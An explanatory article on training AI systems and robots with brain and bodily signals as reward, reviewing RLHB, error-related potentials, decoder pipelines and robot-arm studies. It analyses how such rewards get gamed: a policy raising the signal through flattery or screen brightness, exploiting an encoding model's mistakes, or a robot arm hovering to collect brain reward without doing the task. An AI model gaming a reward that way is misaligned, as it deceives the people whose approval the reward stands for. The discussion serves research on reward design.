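# Physiological signals as training feedback for AI, and whether they can be gamed

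## What it means to train an AI on bodily signals, and why people propose it

AI systems such as chatbots learn part of their behaviour from human opinion. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training then makes answers like it more likely. Several researchers and companies have proposed taking some of this feedback from the person's brain or body instead. They would record the person's reaction to an answer and train the system on the recording. Such measurements are called physiological signals, and they can come from electrodes on the scalp, sweat on the fingertips or a camera pointed at the pupil. This kind of feedback is called implicit because it comes from a reaction, without anyone having to ask for a rating.

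Every version of the idea follows the same four steps. A person sees an output, such as a sentence, a picture or a robot arm reaching for the wrong block. A sensor records the person's response. A decoder, which is a model that estimates a mental state from a recorded signal, converts the response into a number, such as a 0.8 probability that the person has just noticed an error. Training then adjusts the system so that its outputs score better. Each step can fail separately. The person may be reacting to a noise in the corridor, the sensor may pick up a clenched jaw, the decoder may confuse surprise with disapproval, and training may find outputs that score well for unintended reasons.

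Uko (2026), in *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent*, describes a recent system that detects the "that's not what I meant" reaction in a user's brainwaves, so that an AI could notice a misunderstanding and try again. Training an AI on that reaction is a bigger step than using it to correct a misunderstanding in the moment, because training changes how the AI behaves afterwards, including towards people who never wore a sensor.

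Supporters hope that these signals carry more information than ratings and are harder to game. Gaming means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward stands for. For example, a chatbot can game ordinary ratings by learning to flatter the people who rate it. Whether heartbeats or brainwaves are any safer depends on how the measurements are used in training.

### Ratings, rewards and decoders

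The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's policy, the rule that maps situations to actions or outputs, to increase a number called the reward. For a language model, the policy π(y|x) is the probability of producing output y given input x. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, so RLHF learns one from people's choices.

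Raters compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each output a score r(x,y). The usual assumption is that a rater prefers output y₁ to output y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A gap of 1 between two scores then corresponds to a 73% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring output, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. The policy then generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards those with high scores. Raters are mostly not involved at this stage, and the reward model replaces their judgments on a very large number of outputs that no person will read.

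Physiological signals can enter this process through two kinds of model. A decoder infers a person's mental state from a recording of their brain or body. An encoding model predicts the brain or body response from the stimulus alone, without a recording. *Encoding and Decoding Language in the Brain with Language Models* (Negi, Lamarre and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial that covers both. The difference matters a good deal for gaming, because a decoder judges an output by a living person's response, while an encoding model judges it by a software prediction of that response.

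Commercial decoders already exist. *Arctop and the Intelligence Layer for Brain Data* (Carter, 2026), an interview with Arctop's chief executive, Dan Furman, describes software that sits between a wearable sensor and an app and estimates whether the wearer is focused, bored, stressed, learning or confused. Furman compares the software to a doctor who interprets a thermometer's reading. The comparison is fair, but a decoder has to learn what signals mean from examples in which somebody already knew the mental state, either because the person reported it or because an experimenter set up a situation that ought to produce it. Calibration therefore still depends on deliberate reports and experimenters' assumptions, even when the finished product doesn't require users to report anything.

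### What the sensors pick up

The sensor determines what data a decoder receives. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) compares the main brain-recording techniques, and the cost grades for the three brain measures below follow that comparison. EEG (electroencephalography) records electrical activity from the scalp. fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) and fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) measure brain activity indirectly, through blood flow. The timings are rough textbook values.

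| Signal | Speed | Cost and comfort | What moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Milliseconds; a response to a noticed error arrives within about half a second | Low; wearable | Surprise, errors, attention; also blinks and muscle tension |
| fMRI | Peaks about five seconds after the event | High; the person lies still in a scanner | Activity anywhere in the brain, including deep regions linked to reward |
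| fNIRS | Several seconds | Medium; wearable | Activity near the brain's surface, such as mental effort; also blood flow in the scalp |
| Skin conductance | Begins one to three seconds after the event | Low; electrodes on the hand | Arousal of any kind, pleasant or unpleasant; also heat and movement |
| Heart rate | Several seconds | Low; a wristband will do | Stress, effort, attention; also breathing, posture and exercise |
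| Pupil size | About a fifth of a second for light, around a second for effort | Low to medium; a camera | Brightness above all; also effort, arousal and surprise |
| Gaze | Tenths of a second | Low with a webcam, higher with a dedicated tracker | What the person is attending to; also deliberate choice |

A faster signal makes it easier to tell which part of an output caused a response. Someone reading four words a second is about twenty words past a given word when the fMRI response to it peaks, and the responses to the words in between overlap with it. With EEG, the lag is only a word or two. fMRI's delay hardly matters for judging a whole answer, and Donoso argues that it would be good enough for that, with EEG or a similarly fast technique reserved for feedback on single words or phrases. Eye tracking could help with this finer feedback by showing which passage the person was reading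 when the response began.

The last column is more of a worry than the speeds, because none of these signals has a single cause. Skin conductance rises with delight, alarm and a hot room, and pupils widen at a clever answer but also when the screen dims. *Truth and Trust* (2025) tried to detect whether people believed short factual statements, using skin conductance and an optical pulse sensor. Its models generalised only to a limited extent, and it describes states like belief as faint and dependent on both the individual and the context. Brain measures are more direct but have a similar problem. One brain region takes part in many mental processes, so activity in a "reward region" is evidence of reward, not proof of it. Donoso acknowledges this, and answers that methods exist to test and improve such inferences.

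Researchers also have to choose between detail and convenience. Thousands of raters could wear EEG or fNIRS sensors, but these pick up little from the deep brain regions of most interest for human values. The technique that can reach those regions needs a scanner. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) chose convenience in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*. They recorded 25 people with fNIRS across a robot task and two simple video games, aiming to infer from the recordings how well the agent was performing.

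### The proposals

AI safety researchers have sketched several ways in which brain recordings could help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The most direct is to provide more detailed feedback about human approval. Some alignment schemes depend on a human judge. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue and a person decides who won. The verdict is often a single yes or no, and a brain recording might add how confident, uneasy or amused the judge was. People find it hard to introspect along fifteen dimensions at once, so a sensor that could separate them would provide information that a questionnaire does not. But a rating from 1 to 10 also gives more information than a yes or no, at almost no cost, and nobody has shown that brain recordings improve on it by enough to justify the equipment. If the relevant brain regions are too deep for a headset to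 record, skin conductance and facial expressions may work better.

Imitation is another possible use of brain data. Language models learn to imitate what people write. A model could instead learn to predict both the text and some of the brain activity that accompanied it, or it could take the brain data as an extra input and still predict only the text. Proponents hope the model would then reason about the sentence somewhat as the writer did, whereas a model trained on text alone might reach the same words through a very different process. This use has little to do with reward, and gaming in the narrow sense is less of a concern.

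Value learning is the most ambitious of these ideas and the least worked out. It involves inferring what people value from their behaviour, but each choice has many possible explanations. Neural data might rule some of them out. One objection is that more data about people does not automatically make a system safer. In some theoretical designs, the system accepts correction only because it is uncertain about what the human wants, and it would lose that reason to defer if it could predict the human accurately. On this view, brain data is worth adding only to a design for which there is an argument that more data leads to better outcomes.

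Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company in Lausanne, expresses the general hope in simple notation. B(t) is a person's brain activity over time, A(t) is the person's observable actions, and B\*(t) is the part of the brain activity that available instruments can record. Voluntary actions originate in the brain, so A(t) is a kind of projection of B(t) that leaves much out. Text and ratings both belong to A(t). The hypothesis is that B\*(t) contains parts of B(t) that never show up in A(t), and that a model could learn from them. The premise about projection is almost trivially true, but the hypothesis needs empirical testing, because a recording could contain much that is missing from behaviour and still contain nothing about what the person values. Donoso presents the paper as theoretical and does not test the method.

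The method is reinforcement learning from human brain, or RLHB. Its objective is

J(θ) = E[ r(x,y) + α B(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

θ is the set of adjustable parameters of the policy π, and training adjusts them to make J as large as possible. E is an average over inputs x, which come from a dataset, and outputs y, which the policy produces. The term r(x,y) is the score from the ordinary reward model, which is trained on people's stated preferences. The new term, B(x,y), is a single number derived from a neural signal of valuation, for example in the ventral striatum or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, two regions that respond to reward and value. The weight α sets how much B counts, and when α is zero the formula is ordinary RLHF. The final term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is normally the model before this stage of training.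 The penalty grows as the new policy gives its outputs much higher probability than π_ref would, and the weight β sets how strong the penalty is.

A standard result for objectives of this shape makes the role of B clearer. If B is a fixed function of x and y, the best possible policy is

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x,y) + α B(x,y)) / β )

so an output whose B rises by δ becomes e^(αδ/β) times as likely relative to the alternatives. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, one extra unit of B makes an output about twenty times as likely. The formula contains nothing to distinguish a unit of real appreciation from a unit of decoder error. Random error that has nothing to do with the output tends to average out over many recordings. Error that favours a particular kind of output does not, and the exponential magnifies it.

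Donoso allows B to be either measured or predicted. Measuring it is slow because each output has to be shown to a person wearing a sensor. Like ordinary RLHF, RLHB would need to score outputs that no rater has seen, so at any large scale a "neural predictor" would supply most of the values. This predictor is an encoding model that learns from recordings, and the policy may then train against it without anyone's brain activity being measured.

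Adding B to the reward is only one proposed use of bodily signals. Signs of confidence could decide how much weight a rating gets, signs of surprise could flag outputs for closer review, and signs of distress could count as a penalty. Donoso also suggests training the reward model to predict neural signals and ratings together, in the hope of making it more robust. These options would probably fail in different ways. A large enough B in the formula above can make up for a poor rating, which a confidence signal that only adjusts the rating's weight cannot do. When α is 0.3, an output with r = 0.6 and B = 2 scores 1.2 and beats an output with r = 1 and B = 0, which scores 1.0.

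Donoso argues reasonably that putting EEG headsets on raters would add little to the cost of RLHF, which already involves paying people to judge outputs. A companion method, chain of thought from human brain, would apply similar signals to steps of reasoning, using the neural term to penalize continuations that look unreliable.

A bolder 2026 proposal, reinforcement learning from brain feedback, uses a listener's decoded EEG as a continuous source of reward during a conversation. In Donoso's scheme, by contrast, a person judges a finished output and the neural term supplements the ratings. The 2026 design treats the listener's mental state as hidden, so the language model must estimate it from noisy signs. The reward combines the accuracy of the model's predictions, a quantity called cognitive resonance, and any objectives specific to the application. Training starts with supervised examples,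 then calibrates the predictors, and then uses reinforcement learning. The proposal's backers have built a proof-of-concept platform. They hope the model will keep the resulting skills without the EEG, so that ordinary users would need no headset, but this remains a hypothesis.

Zander Labs, a German neurotechnology company, proposes replacing manual feedback in RLHF with brain-derived measures in its undated post *Passive BCIs for Reinforcement Learning*. A passive brain-computer interface (BCI) reads brain activity that a person produces anyway, without trying to send a command. In the post's hypothetical example, a drone searches for a missing person while someone who knows the terrain watches. When the drone strays, the operator's brain produces an error signal, and the drone turns back without anyone touching the controls. Researchers have run experiments of this general type, mostly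 with robots and simple games. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reported faster learning with the decoders of nearly all its twelve participants.

Encord, a firm that produces training data for robots, is now testing the same company's headset. At a warehouse in California, a worker pulls blocks from a wobbling tower while sensors record brain activity, which is supposed to mark moments of error, intention and surprise. According to the Ukrainian-language report *Мозкові хвилі стали наступним кроком до фізичного ШІ* (Сизов, 2026), Encord plans to test whether a first set of this data improves its customers' models before deciding on anything larger. Many of the people who argue for these signals have products in the field, which is a reason to wait for results like Encord's, though not an argument against the idea.

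### Why the signal might be harder to game

People usually argue that bodily signals resist gaming because the body cannot lie. This argument is better treated as several claims, since each could be true or false independently of the others and they protect against different things.

One argument for using bodily signals is that they are involuntary. A rater can click "good" out of boredom, politeness or self-interest, but cannot easily decide whether to be surprised. Donoso notes that at least some valuation processes happen without voluntary action or intent, and considers them somewhat objective for that reason. But people may still be able to influence a response that starts automatically. They can hold their breath, tense a muscle, look away or think about something upsetting, and the long dispute over the polygraph is largely about how well such tricks work.

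People also can't overrule an involuntary signal, a drawback that supporters of these signals seldom mention. A rater who notices that an answer is manipulative can mark it down despite enjoying it, but if the reward comes from their skin response, they can't withhold it. The property that makes a signal hard for the person to fake could therefore make it easier for something else to exploit.

Another argument for using bodily signals is that they come before deliberate reporting, so the person has had no chance to edit them. Zander Labs emphasises this, and expects passive interfaces to capture the whole evaluation, from the first subconscious reaction to the considered judgement. This could help with socially awkward topics, where people's first reactions may well differ from their public answers. But the early reaction is also less informed, so the considered answer is more useful when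 an error takes work to find. A reader's brain may respond within half a second to a word that looks wrong, but it cannot respond that quickly to a bug that takes ten minutes of testing to find, or to a false citation that looks exactly like a true one.

Proponents also claim that the signal holds information that ratings lack. Zander Labs lists fine-grained feedback on single words, a view of the reasoning behind a judgement, and separate readings for states such as workload and surprise. This would matter for gaming because a measurement with different weaknesses might expose a system that has learned to please raters. For that to work, the signal has to improve predictions of what the person values when the rating is already known. A recording that contains preference information may not do this, because the rating may already contain all of it. *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* used EEG to record the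 brain activity of twenty-one people while they compared pairs of answers from AI models that handle both images and text. The recordings appeared to contain information about their preferences, but combining them with existing reward models did not perform better than the reward models alone.

This claim is hard to check, even in principle. Researchers commonly validate a decoder by testing how well it predicts people's ratings, but a decoder that did this perfectly would only reproduce the ratings, perhaps more cheaply or quickly, and couldn't serve as an independent check on them. If a decoder's output differs from the ratings, it may reflect something deeper that the ratings miss, or it may simply be wrong. Determining which requires a third source of truth, such as the person's opinion a week later or the actual consequences of following the advice. The argument that bodily signals provide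 extra information is strongest where such a source exists.

### Who could do the gaming

The phrase "harder to fake" doesn't specify who might do the faking. Gaming can start with the person whose body supplies the signal, the system in training, or whoever builds or runs the decoder.

The person being measured is usually the one suspected of gaming the signal. A paid rater might want to finish quickly, and a user might want the system to favour a cause or a product. Either could use a countermeasure, which is anything a person does on purpose to change their measured result. The claims about involuntariness and timing address this case, and if they hold, giving dishonest feedback takes more effort than clicking the wrong button. They help less when a person reacts sincerely but unusually, or is distracted.

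A system can game a bodily signal without intending to deceive, because reinforcement learning favours whatever raised the reward before. An output can produce the real mental state by undesirable means, as when flattery produces pleasure. It can also change the signal without changing the mental state, as when an image's brightness alters the width of the pupil. If the reward comes from an encoding model, the output can exploit that model's mistakes without affecting any living person. *Towards generative AI based fMRI paradigms* (Gallitto, 2025) uses reinforcement learning in a way that resembles the first two routes. Its method is called reinforcement learning with brain feedback, though its aim is different: it searches for the stimuli that best drive a person's brain activity. A first test varied the contrast and flicker of a checkerboard pattern. Such a search is useful to a neuroscientist,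 but it would be a fault in a system whose reward is supposed to represent human approval.

Whoever builds or runs the decoder has the most opportunity to game the feedback, and may be able to do so simply through design choices. They choose which mental states count as good, whose recordings the decoder learns from, where the threshold for "satisfied" lies and how large α should be. A tutoring company and an advertiser could buy the same software for reading boredom and focus, then use it to train for different things. The 2026 proposal that includes the application's own objectives in the reward explicitly allows for such choices, and it raises the question of where empathic computing ends and persuasive computing begins. Changing the labels or thresholds changes what the system learns from the same brain activity, and the person wearing the headset would feel no difference.

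## Error-related brain signals as a reward for robots

Most attempts to train a machine on brain activity have relied on one signal, the error-related potential (ErrP), a brief change in the EEG after a person makes a mistake or sees a machine make one. It arrives quickly, takes no effort to produce and already means something like "that was wrong", so it is an obvious candidate for a reward. Researchers have used it to teach a robot what hand gestures mean, to speed up software that plays simple games and to guide a simulated arm past obstacles. In most of these experiments, however, nobody watched the machine while it learned.

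### What the signal looks like

The response to a single error is hard to see because it is only a few millionths of a volt, smaller than the rest of the EEG. To reveal it, researchers show someone many correct and many incorrect actions, line up the recordings at the moment each action began, average the two groups separately and subtract one average from the other. Activity unrelated to the action mostly cancels out, leaving a wave that is strongest over the front and middle of the scalp. When a person watches a machine make an error, the wave typically has a negative peak about a quarter of a second after the error becomes visible and a positive peak roughly a tenth of a second later, often followed by a slower negative swing. These are rough textbook values that vary with the task. After a person's own slip, such as pressing the wrong key, the first negative peak comes sooner, within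 about a tenth of a second.

Researchers call the positive part the error positivity, or Pe. Neuroscience News' *BCI Neurofeedback Amplifies Brainwaves to Detect Micro-Errors*, a 2026 report on work at the University of Texas at Austin, links the Pe to conscious error detection. If that is right, a reward that depends on the Pe will miss errors the observer never notices.

The signal probably comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that helps to monitor performance. *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018) treats this region as the main candidate, and researchers recording directly from monkeys have found cells there that respond when an expected reward fails to appear. Scalp recordings alone can't confirm the source, because different arrangements of active cells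 can produce the same pattern at the electrodes. A missing reward is not quite the same as a mistake, so the monkey findings hint that the signal may have as much to do with broken expectations as with errors.

It also matters whose error it is. Encord's trial with the wobbling tower records people's reactions to what their own hands are doing. PCWPlus' *Agyhullámok segítségével tanítanák és tennék ügyesebbé a robotokat*, a Hungarian report from July 2026, adds that the headset has a camera that follows what the wearer sees. Training a robot by reward instead requires reactions to the robot's behaviour, either from someone who only watches or from someone who gives a command and sees the robot get it wrong.

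### From a recording to a probability

The reward has to rate the one action the robot has just taken, using less than a second of noisy EEG, so an average over hundreds of actions is no use. In 2017, a robotics group in Bremen published a complete example of how to do this.

The group began with calibration, in which each participant wore a cap with 64 electrodes and watched a robot respond to commands such as "move right". The responses were preprogrammed, and in 11% of cases the robot went the wrong way. Four recordings per person gave 320 correct and 40 incorrect actions. The experimenters had planted the errors, so they knew the right label for every action.

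The group then reduced the signal from 5,000 samples a second to 50 and kept only fluctuations between 0.5 and 10 cycles a second, where most of the ErrP lies. This removed mains hum and much of the muscle activity. A second filter combined the signals from the 64 electrodes into eight sums, weighted to emphasize the difference between errors and correct actions. A 0.7-second window holds 35 samples, so each action was represented by 8 × 35 = 280 numbers.

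The decoder was a linear support vector machine, which gives each of the 280 numbers a weight, adds them up and reports an error if the total is above a threshold. Correct actions outnumbered errors eight to one, so a decoder that never reported an error would have been right 89% of the time. The group therefore penalized the decoder more during training for misclassifying an error than for misclassifying a correct action. They measured its performance by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on errors and its accuracy on correct actions. A decoder that never reports an error scores 50% on that measure.

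A robot's movement takes a second or two, and people notice at different moments that it is going wrong, so the exact start of the ErrP is unknown. The group therefore ran the decoder on two overlapping windows, a tenth of a second apart, and counted an action as approved only if neither window contained an ErrP.

Later studies followed the same sequence of steps with different components. The 2025 experiments with robot arms used EEGNet, a small neural network that learns its own filters. It outputs a probability p that the person perceived an error. Training adjusts the network to minimise −[e log p + (1 − e) log(1 − p)], where e is 1 for a real error and 0 otherwise. This penalises a confident wrong answer far more than a hesitant one.

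### From a probability to a reward

Turning p into a reward takes one line. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, published in November 2025, uses

r_total(t) = r_env(t) + α (0.5 − p_t)

where t counts the steps of the task, r_env is the task's own reward and α is a weight, as in Donoso's formula. With α = 0.3, a step that looks wrong with p = 0.9 costs the robot 0.12, and a step with p = 0.2 earns it 0.09. When the decoder has no idea, p is 0.5 and the term vanishes.

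The brain term is attractive because r_env, which rewards success and penalises collisions, is sparse. An arm that moves at random almost never succeeds, so r_env gives it very little to learn from, whereas the brain term gives it a reward at every step. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025), an earlier study from July, used 1 − p instead of 0.5 − p. This doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes are the same length. If an episode ended as soon as the arm succeeded, a reward that is positive at nearly every step would encourage the arm to delay finishing.

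A more general problem with adding a term like α(0.5 − p) is that it can change which policy is best. Reinforcement learning theory has a safe way to give hints, which is to add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores how promising a situation is, s and s′ are the situations before and after the step, and γ discounts later rewards. The robot loses whatever it gained from entering a promising situation when it leaves, so the hint can speed up learning without changing the best policy. Nothing cancels α(0.5 − p) in the same way. An arm that hovers harmlessly, with p at 0.1 and α at 0.3, collects 0.12 a step, or 120 over the 1,000 steps of an episode in the July study. This is perhaps the simplest way to game an ErrP reward, and it requires no fault in the decoder. Whether it earns more than doing the task depends on how large the reward for success is.

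### A robot that learned while people watched

The Bremen experiment is still one of the clearest tests of a live loop, in which a person reacts to a machine as it learns and the reaction immediately changes what the machine does next. After calibration, participants controlled a robot arm with three hand gestures. A motion sensor measured which way the palm faced and how far the hand was closed, and the robot had to learn which of three movements (left, right or forward) each gesture meant. The robot's only reward during this phase was 0 for an ErrP and 1 for its absence.

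The robot learned with a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that treats each choice separately. For every possible movement, the algorithm predicted the reward from the gesture measurements and added a bonus if that prediction was still uncertain. It then chose the movement with the highest total.

Seven people took part with a simulated arm and seven with a real one, including two who did both. During live use, the decoder's balanced accuracy averaged 91% with the simulated arm (individual range 84% to 99%) and 90% with the real arm (73% to 98%). With so few trials, chance alone could have produced a score of nearly 60%. The simulated robot made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first. With the real arm, participants chose their gestures freely, so only they knew the correct movement until the researchers checked the video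 afterwards. This is close to the reward that supporters of implicit feedback want, one that depends on what a person meant and that no programmer wrote down.

The task was easy, though, with three gestures and three preprogrammed movements. The robot also had a head start, because the researchers had first shown the algorithm each gesture three times with simulated perfect feedback. They tested one participant without this pre-training and reported that learning was still stable, with a balanced accuracy of 85%. A single participant is limited evidence, but the result suggests that the robot did not need the head start to learn.

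The decoder's missed errors did more harm than its false alarms. When it missed an error, the robot received full reward for a wrong movement and became more likely to repeat it. A false alarm only withheld a reward, which usually had little effect on learning. Across the seven people who used the real arm, the share of errors the decoder caught correlated very strongly with the robot's performance (magnitude about 0.9). The two-window rule helped because it reduced misses, although it also produced more false alarms.

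A live error signal can also correct a machine without training it. *When a brain interface should undo a command* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) describes an experiment by Paul Weger and colleagues with ten epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their brains for clinical reasons. The patients steered a car in a simple racing game, and an error detector could reverse lane changes they hadn't wanted. Two of them played with the correction running live. The post notes that false alarms can outnumber caught errors once the original commands are reliable. With 95 correct commands and 5 wrong ones, a detector that is right 90% of the time on each kind raises an average of 9.5 false alarms and catches 4.5 real errors. The same can happen with a robot that has nearly finished learning, because it makes few errors. If the signal is used as a reward, a false alarm affects the robot's later behaviour as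 well as the current action.

### Games, and a model in place of the observer

Watching a robot make thousands of attempts at a task is exhausting. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to avoid this in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*. Five people watched software make a move every 1.5 seconds in three small grid games, which involved moving a cursor to a target, catching a falling egg and getting through a maze. A decoder used their EEG signals to distinguish wrong moves from correct ones. It worked best for the maze, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the egg game and 0.77 for the cursor game. The AUC is the chance that the decoder ranks a random wrong move as more error-like than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. A decoder trained only on the egg game still reached 0.81 on the maze.

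Xu and colleagues also tested whether people could press a key instead. They asked online workers to mark each move in the maze as right or wrong, and collected 281 responses at three speeds. At 1.5 seconds a move, and excluding people who labelled fewer than half the moves, the workers correctly marked 74% of the right moves and 53% of the wrong ones. At half a second a move, the figure for wrong moves fell to 22%. This is decent evidence that explicit labels become unreliable when decisions come fast. It is weaker evidence that brain signals are better in general, because unsupervised online workers are easier to outperform than laboratory volunteers, and the workers thought a comfortable speed would be somewhere between 1.5 and 3 seconds or more a move.

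The simplest training method requested a brain response to every move and subtracted a penalty whenever the decoder found an ErrP. The software learned much faster, but one run in the maze needed between about 1,900 and 2,300 responses. At 1.5 seconds a move, that is 47 to 57 minutes of watching, but each session lasted less than 15 minutes per game. At least some of the responses must therefore have come from stored data rather than live viewing.

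The main method did not need one. A search algorithm first generated 10 or 20 complete games, and the participants watched these before any training began. Xu and colleagues then fitted a model of what the observer would have done, in which the probability of choosing move a in situation s is

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / α )

Q(s,a) estimates how good the move is, V(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and α sets how random the choices are. The fitting procedure raises π for moves that produced no ErrP and lowers it for moves that did. It treats the observer as someone who usually but not always picks the best move, so a few wrong labels do limited harm. The fitted Q then supplies an extra reward without further input from the observer. With 20 games, the method cut the number of brain responses from about 2,070 per run to about 510, and the software learned 2.25 times as fast as it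 did without brain data.

Like a reward model in RLHF, the fitted Q can overrate some moves. The design limits this risk by multiplying the extra reward by 3e^(−n/80), where n is the number of games played so far. This weight falls from 3 at the start to 1.1 after 80 games and 0.02 after 400. The brain signal therefore guides early exploration, while the game's own score determines the final behaviour, so the method only works because the game has a score.

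### The arms that nobody watched

The two 2025 studies moved to something harder, a simulated arm with seven joints in the November study and a similar pick-and-place task in July, both on a cluttered table. The arm had to take hold of an object and carry it to a target without hitting anything. In the November study, training lasted 250,000 steps, with these results:

| Weight of brain feedback (α) | Success rate | Collisions |
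|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

The average success rates are only weak evidence that a moderate amount of brain feedback helps and too much does harm, because the spreads around them are so wide. These spreads are presumably standard deviations, and a success rate with a mean of 0.37 can't have a standard deviation above √(0.37 × 0.63) ≈ 0.48. The reported 0.45 is close to that limit, so most evaluations must have ended near complete failure or complete success, with failure more common. Hardly any can have had the arm succeeding about a third of the time.

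The study doesn't report the number of independent runs for this comparison, so it is unclear how much the difference between 0.22 and 0.37 means. With five runs per setting, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.26, and a gap of 0.15 would be unremarkable. With 60 runs per setting, the standard error would be about 0.08, and the gap would be on the edge of conventional significance. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require about 120 runs per setting. The drop from 0.37 to 0.14 is larger and more likely to be real, but it would still be within chance with five runs per setting. Part of the lead for the weight of 0.3 also comes from selection, since the best of five noisy results tends to look better than it is.

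The faster learning with nearly all twelve participants' decoders is better evidence, because it repeats. But if all twelve were compared with the same set of sparse-reward runs, the results are not independent, since an unlucky set would make every decoder look better. The study also suggests that a high weight makes the arm cautious about collisions, which might be useful where safety is important. However, the spread in collisions is eight times the mean, and an arm that makes little progress has fewer chances to hit something.

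Kim and colleagues got a clearer result in July. After 150,000 training steps, the arm with brain feedback succeeded 39% of the time, and the arm with the sparse reward never did. A third arm, with a hand-designed reward that measured its progress along a good path, reached 54%. But the strongest weight they tried for the brain signal, 0.7, worked best, whereas in the November study a weight of 0.5 was worse than no brain feedback. The two studies differ in the reward formula and the length of training, among other things, so the weights may not be comparable, and they don't support a general rule about how much a brain signal should count.

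A bigger problem is that the people whose brain signals were used never saw the arm. Both studies replayed recordings from a public dataset that Ehrlich and Cheng had collected in Munich years earlier. The participants sat in front of a screen where a square appeared to the left, to the right or above, and pressed the matching arrow key. In one version, a cursor then moved towards or away from the square, and in the other, a small humanoid robot turned its head towards or away from it. About a third of a second after the movement began, a green or red frame around the square confirmed whether the response had been correct.

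Neither study gives the rule for matching people's reactions to a head turn with the arm's movements. The simulator may have scored each movement and then picked a recording of the appropriate kind. In that case, the experiment tested whether an arm can learn from a fairly good automatic reward after a decoder has added noise to it. It seems that it can, which is useful to know, but the evaluation came from the simulator, not a person. If the recordings instead ran in sequence regardless of what the arm did, the reward carried no information about the arm's behaviour from either a person or the simulator, and the improvement would need some other explanation.

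The choice of recordings also raises doubts about the decoders. Ehrlich and Cheng could tell correct from incorrect actions with 90.6% accuracy for the cursor but only 69.0% for the robot's head, although the two tasks were otherwise identical. Decoders lost so much accuracy when moved from one task to the other that they advised against it, and a real arm would be a third task. The July study also cut the recordings into two-second windows, long enough to include the response to the red or green frame. Its decoder may therefore have learned partly from people's reactions to being told the answer, and nobody can tell them the answer when the robot's correct behaviour is unknown.

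### Error or surprise

All of these designs treat an ErrP as a sign that the robot made an error. It could instead be a sign that the observer was surprised, and in most experiments the errors are also unexpected. In the Bremen calibration only one action in nine was an error, so a decoder that detected any rare event would have passed. If the signal tracks surprise, then during training a robot that finds a better route than the observer had in mind would be penalised, and a robot that keeps failing in the same way would gradually stop being penalised, because the observer comes to expect the failure. The reward would then favour predictable behaviour, and a predictably bad robot could score about as well as a good one.

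The obvious way to separate the two is to make errors common. In half of Ehrlich and Cheng's blocks, the machine responded wrongly 50% of the time, against 20% in the rest. They varied the rate to stop people getting used to it, and their main accuracy figures do not distinguish between the two conditions. Even at 50% the separation is incomplete, because there were two wrong directions and each came up only a quarter of the time. People may also keep expecting a machine to obey them after it has failed repeatedly. The Bremen group listed the effect of frequent robot errors on the ErrP as a topic for future research.

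Other experiments have varied the size of the error. In one, sixteen people steered a cursor towards a target while the software occasionally rotated the cursor's path by different angles. The decoder's output rose with the angle, though not in proportion, and predicted how large a rotation each person needed before noticing it. So the signal is graded and follows what the person perceives. But this doesn't show whether the signal reflects error or surprise, because a larger deviation is both more wrong and more unexpected.

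Xu and colleagues found a difference that neither account neatly predicts. The decoder recognised 77% of errors in which the software in the maze moved to a wrong square, but 72% of those in which it wrongly stayed where it was. Nine of the ten errors that were easiest to detect were wrong moves. They suggest that some errors matter more to the observer. A more mundane explanation is that a move gives the eye more to react to than standing still does. If so, a robot rewarded for avoiding ErrPs has a slight incentive to do nothing, which fits well with the hovering arm.

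Psychologists have long argued about the negative wave that follows feedback about wins and losses, a signal closely related to the ErrP. Some think it reflects whether an outcome was better or worse than expected. Others think it reflects only how far the outcome was from the expectation, in either direction. Experiments that vary the two separately have not yet settled the disagreement.

The most direct attempt to separate them in human–AI interaction is the study behind Uko's report on the "that's not what I meant" reaction. KAIST, a South Korean university, announced it in September 2026 under the name Neural Value Alignment, after the paper by Xin Xu and colleagues appeared online in August. The team, which included researchers from Microsoft Research Asia, recorded EEG from people watching an AI perform tasks and distinguished two reactions. A reward prediction error occurs when the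 AI pursues the wrong goal, for example by handing someone a cup when they wanted to drink from it. A state prediction error occurs when the goal is right but the method is unexpected, as when the AI fetches a bottle instead of the cup. The two errors produced different EEG patterns, and a third pattern appeared when both occurred at once.

This is evidence that the EEG contains both kinds of information, and that treating every ErrP-like response as "wrong" discards some of it. The team's proposed algorithm keeps the goal and changes the method after a state prediction error, and reconsiders the goal after a reward prediction error. This would be better than applying the same penalty to both, but the algorithm would still abandon an unexpected method even if it was a good one.

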